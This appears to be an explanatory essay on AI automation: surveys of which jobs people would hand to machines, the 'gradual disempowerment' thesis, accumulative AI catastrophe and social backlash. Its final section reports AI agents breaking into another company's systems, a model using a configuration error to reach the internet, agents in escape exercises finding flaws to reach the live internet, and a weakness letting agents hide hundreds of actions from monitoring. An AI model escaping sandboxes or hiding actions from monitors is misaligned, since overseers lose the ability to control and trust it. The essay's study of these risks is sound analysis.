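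For 30% of occupations, a majority supported full automation with today's AI. That share rose to 58% if AI were better and cheaper. Participants also rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, seven statements about whether using AI in the job was wrong in itself, such as "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines". The average rating was clearly above the midpoint for about 12% of occupations, which Friis and Riley call morally repugnant to automate.

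In the blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), clergy scored highest at 5.91, followed by childcare workers (5.86), therapists for couples and families (5.64), judges in administrative cases (5.62) and athletes (5.52). File clerks scored lowest at 2.17. The highest-scoring jobs fit Susskind's limits well. People may want clergy, childcare workers and therapists to feel for them, they watch athletes for their human achievement, and many want a person to answer for a legal decision.

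If none of the 12% of occupations that people found morally repugnant to automate had majority support for automation, then another 30% also lacked it. For that 30%, most people did not support automation even if AI were better and cheaper, but they had no clear moral objection. SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a reprinted Harvard article, mentions bakers and nuclear reactor operators among the jobs that people hesitated to automate.

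The rise from 30% to 58% may exaggerate how much opinion changed. With 25 ratings, an occupation can gain majority support when one person changes sides, so a small shift in opinion could have produced majorities for many occupations. The percentages also count every occupation equally, however many people work in it. Participants were not asked about their own jobs, which may have made them more willing to accept machines.

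Even so, the survey gives the redefinition claim some support. People object to automating many occupations because they doubt that the machine is good enough, and say they would stop objecting if it were. But Kelly's worker accepts the loss of a job after a machine has taken it, while these participants were willing to give up whole occupations that people still do. *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from Harvard Business School AI Institute, cites cashiers as a case where public acceptance is ahead of what AI can do. Machines could take over such jobs without people having to change their minds.

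The work in the repugnant 12% has not been redefined, and better performance alone may not change that. But people object on principle less often than this suggests. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) examined the reasons people gave for accepting or rejecting particular uses of AI. Arguments based on a rule instead of consequences were most common for an AI elementary school teacher, but even then they made up only 30% of the reasons. An AI lawyer was second, at 22%.

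Even when most people support using AI for a task, a minority may never accept it. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most participants did not oppose AI, but most of those who did said they would still oppose it if it proved beneficial. At a school, 70% of parents could support an AI teacher while most of the other 30% were unwilling to consider one.

### What workers would hand over

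In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 American occupations about tasks they did themselves. The survey ran from January to May 2025 and covered 844 tasks that people can do on a computer. Participants first considered whether they enjoyed each task and whether they feared losing their job. They then imagined an AI that could do the task completely and answered "how much do you want it to do it for you?" on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

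The average was above 3 for 46.1% of tasks. Few tasks drew strong responses either way, with 7% averaging at least 4 and 6% averaging 2 or less. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks averaged above 3. Some people in that sector wanted help with tedious parts of their work but not with making content.

In 69% of the ratings of 3 or higher, workers said automation would free their time for more valuable work, and were picturing themselves still employed. The phrase "do it for you" also sounds more like an offer from an assistant than the loss of a job, so these answers don't show that workers would accept being replaced.

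Shao and colleagues also asked AI experts how well AI could already do each task. If people quickly stopped seeing a task as human work once machines could do it, workers should most want to hand over the tasks AI does best. The correlation between the workers' and experts' ratings was only 0.17, where 0 means the two rankings are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. This is weak evidence against quick redefinition, because many workers may not have known what AI could do, and few had yet handed the tasks over. Workers also wanted more human involvement than the experts considered necessary in 47.5% of tasks.

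Doubts about performance were again the most common objection. When workers described how they might use AI, 28% expressed concern or another negative feeling. Of these, 45% didn't trust it to be accurate or capable, 23% feared for their jobs, and 16% said it lacked human qualities.

People can also draw a moral line within a single job. Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals which tasks they gave to AI. One academic accepted its help with the key points of a lecture but would not let it write the whole thing, because "That wouldn't be my contribution". A survey about lecturers as a whole would miss this distinction. She could still give AI more and more of the lecture, as long as she felt it was hers.

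### Do people act on these opinions?

Shao and colleagues compared their survey results with records of how people used the chatbot Claude in December 2024 and January 2025. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of Claude use. Some of these occupations may be small, and some employers may not allow chatbots, but the comparison shows that wanting to hand over a task can be a poor guide to whether anyone has done so.

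Moral objections may predict behaviour better. Researchers measured how strongly people objected to AI on moral grounds, then tested some of them again after 75 days and others after 573 days. Those with stronger objections were more reluctant to use AI in a task, even when it would have helped them. Moral objections can therefore last more than a year and a half and affect what people do, at least when little is at stake.

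None of this shows whether opinions change after a handover. Friis and Riley asked people to imagine better AI, and Shao and colleagues asked about tasks that workers still did. To test redefinition properly, researchers would have to ask the same people before and after machines took over the work. Riley suspects that people may become less comfortable once automation starts, the opposite of what the redefinition claim predicts.

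Even that test could miss a slower change, because the adults in these surveys grew up with human teachers, therapists and clergy. If views shift mainly as new generations replace old ones, as Weber argued, the people to ask about childcare will be those whom machines looked after as children.

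## Does a gradual handover leave time to respond?

If machines take over tasks gradually, people should be able to see the change coming and adapt their schools, taxes and laws to it. Based on their office data, Mertens and colleagues think AI is unlikely to overtake people across large groups of tasks from one year to the next, so governments still have time to build institutions that can cope with lost jobs. But they also think this gradual change, which they call a rising tide, leaves fewer kinds of work for displaced people to move into.

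In their data, the models' failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If that pace continued, a student who started a five-year course in autumn 2025 would graduate when models failed about a quarter as often as when she enrolled. That gives some warning, but legislation can take much longer. The British Parliament took 87 years to get from its first, weak act on climbing boys, the children who swept chimneys, to a ban that worked.

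The conclusion also assumes that people who see the change will want to correct it, and will still have the power to.

### When institutions need people less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could little by little, and permanently, lose the ability to influence their own future, even if AI never improves in a sudden jump and no AI system plots to take over.

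They start from the reasons why the economy, the state and culture serve people at all. People steer all three on purpose, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But all three have also depended on human work and thought. This second reason is easy to overlook, because nobody has ever seen a society without it. The argument then runs as follows:

1. **The economy.** About 60% of American output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Firms pay people because they need them, and people spend the money on what they want. When machines become cheaper, a firm that keeps its staff loses business to one that doesn't. Less money then reaches workers, and firms have less reason to make what workers want.
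2. **The state.** Governments need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI companies pay most of the tax, a government gains less by educating its citizens or giving them a say. Human soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, while machines might not.
3. **Culture.** Ideas have needed people to spread them, so ideas that ruined their followers tended to die out. That limit weakens if AI systems write, choose and pass on much of what people read and watch.
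4. **All three together.** Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising. If the state taxes those companies and pays everybody an income, people come to depend on the state just when it has stopped depending on them.

Each decision in a gradual handover can be sensible. Suppose a finance minister can afford either an engineering college or a power station for data centres. While most of her tax revenue comes from wages, the engineers' taxes will pay back the cost of the college. Once most of it comes from AI companies, the power station brings in more. She may switch from the college to the power station without becoming any less honest or well-meaning.

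The early signs may be encouraging. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before machines have taken over the last tasks. People could also enjoy less crime and better public services while losing influence over both. Their politicians might stay in office as the sincere figureheads Hall imagined. By the time people had a strong reason to object, they might have little bargaining power left.

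The best evidence for this comes from countries that depend on oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues cite research on such "rentier states", whose governments need less from their citizens and can be less responsive to them. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Rich democracies also spend heavily on retired people, who do little paid work but do vote. Votes can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs. In both cases, though, the officials, soldiers and most of the workforce were still human, so we can't infer from either how well votes would protect people if machines did nearly everything.

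### Giving work back to people

Kulveit and colleagues describe the loss of influence as effectively irreversible. Even an ordinary handover can be hard to undo, because people stop learning the work. They may stop before machines can do it, since students avoid a trade they expect machines to take over and firms see no point in training them. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". Fewer people then have the skills, so the machine is needed more when it arrives.

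Suppose 40,000 people of evenly spread ages practise a trade, and each works for 40 years. If training stops, 1,000 retire each year without a replacement. After ten years, 30,000 are left, and reviving the trade would be fairly easy. After thirty years, 10,000 are left, all within ten years of retirement. After forty years, nobody is left to teach it, and the tools are probably gone too.

The US Naval Academy reversed one such loss in time. In the late 1990s it stopped teaching celestial navigation, which means finding a ship's position from the sun and stars, because satellites had made it seem obsolete. It resumed teaching it in 2015 because officers worried that an enemy could jam or hack the satellite signals. Merchant officers had kept learning the skill because their licences required it, and anyone could still buy a sextant and the yearly almanac. The Academy restored the skill only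 as a backup, and Navy ships still navigate by satellite.

Redefining a task as unfit for humans makes it harder to take back from machines. The navy did not face this obstacle with star sights, because nobody had decided that taking them was beneath an officer. Suppose, though, that machines have sentenced offenders for fifty years, and that schoolchildren learn about human judges as they now learn about trial by ordeal. If people then came to distrust the machines, they would need new law schools, and they would also have to bring back a practice they had grown up thinking of as unjust.

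### Many small harms, or one broken link

A gradual change could also end abruptly. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Atoosa Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two routes to a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. On the "decisive" route, a superintelligent machine causes it in one abrupt event. On the "accumulative" route, many smaller harms from AI weaken society until it can no longer withstand a shock it might once have survived.

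Her illustration is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have made people distrust the news and each other, and criminals can break into networks through household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments that no longer trust one another fail to coordinate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

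In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the economy may run smoothly to the end, without people in charge of it. Kasirzadeh, by contrast, expects a breakdown, and the years before it are useful only if somebody notices the damage adding up. She proposes a network of bodies that would each watch one sector and share their data, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. But she leaves open which signals would show that a collapse was near.

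Her scenario is a thought experiment without a probability, so it shows at most that such a collapse is conceivable. One objection is that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted it. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but weaker evidence that one would be permanent, since world output was above its pre-pandemic level by 2021.

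Jones gives another reason why harm might come before the handover is finished. Weak links delay faster growth, but breaking a single one can do great damage. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering would leave most of the economy's bottlenecks in place, but a criminal could still use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

Weakening one part of a system can do far more harm than improving one part does good. Suppose a payment system works only when all ten of its parts work, and each works 99% of the time. The whole system then works about 90% of the time. Using AI to make one part perfect would raise that to 91%, while an attacker who used AI to cut one part's reliability to 50% would lower it to 46%.

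In other systems, an attacker has to complete every step. A thief facing ten locks on one door has to open them all, and someone who has used AI to design a virus still has to grow it. The difficult steps slow the attacker down and give everyone else time to respond. Still, slow economic growth is a poor guide to how much time is left, because the economy could look ordinary in the year that someone breaks a critical safeguard.

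### Would people go along with it?

Both accounts describe societies that put up little resistance. Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks this makes the accounts implausible. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that technology in such scenarios advances almost unhindered, with plenty of feedback that makes the risks worse but none that holds them back. The most explicit example he cites is a model of self-improving AI by Ishizaki and Sugiyama, which assumes "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. Kulveit and colleagues do not explicitly assume this.

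Jedlička describes several ways in which society could change the course of AI:

- People act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not it is true, just as frightened depositors can ruin a sound bank.
- Those who expect to lose can organize. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI.
- Early choices are hard to undo, and countries make different ones. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States, so it may spread at different speeds.
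- Some people grow attached to AI companions and defend them, while others rebel because they feel controlled.

Jedlička imagines these pressures dividing society into "AI-loyalists", many of whom make their living from the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", many of whom have lost theirs. The conflict could begin before machines reach any technical threshold. He calls this a "social singularity", a sharp break in social life caused by people's expectation of the technological singularity. If the reaction were strong enough to redirect or stop AI development, the prediction of a singularity would have helped to prevent one. A gradual handover could then still have a clear turning point, caused by people rather than by a machine.

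This is a good answer to anyone who expects the handover to be peaceful, but only a partial answer to Kulveit and colleagues. They thought people would not necessarily notice what was happening and stop it, because the same pressures would affect every institution people might use to resist. They also argued that a state with advanced AI might predict protests and shut them down before they grew.

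Jedlička mentions the argument about protest but doesn't explain why such a state would fail. His main reply is that disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked revolts, though he concedes that the direct effects were often short-lived. The British government, for example, sent troops against the machine-breakers, and the power loom spread anyway. Those troops were also human and could have refused their orders, a safeguard that Kulveit and colleagues expect to disappear.

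Differences between countries may also help less than he hopes. If cautious countries fall behind, the most powerful economies could be those where people have the least influence.

Jedlička's argument is strongest on timing. People who fear losing their influence can use it while governments and employers still need them. Kulveit and colleagues also think intervention is still possible. They suggest taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes. But they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Jedlička accepts that the process could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and that a government might suppress that unrest. The two papers therefore differ more on whether enough people would act early than on what could happen.

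### The pauses of 2026

AI companies could also slow down voluntarily, and in 2026 two of them briefly did. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement-learning training. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

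OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time it paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI said it resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training.

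According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had restarted training three weeks earlier. On 22 October, the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses they found when reviewing OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not checked the fixes.

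These pauses show that a leading developer can stop without being legally required to, even when competitors carry on. They are much weaker evidence that developers could slow the handover of human work. OpenAI paused for only eleven days, and it used them to secure its systems rather than to give others time to adapt. It also had an obvious reason to stop, because a model had got out onto the internet. If machines take over one more routine decision each week, no single week gives developers a clear reason to stop.
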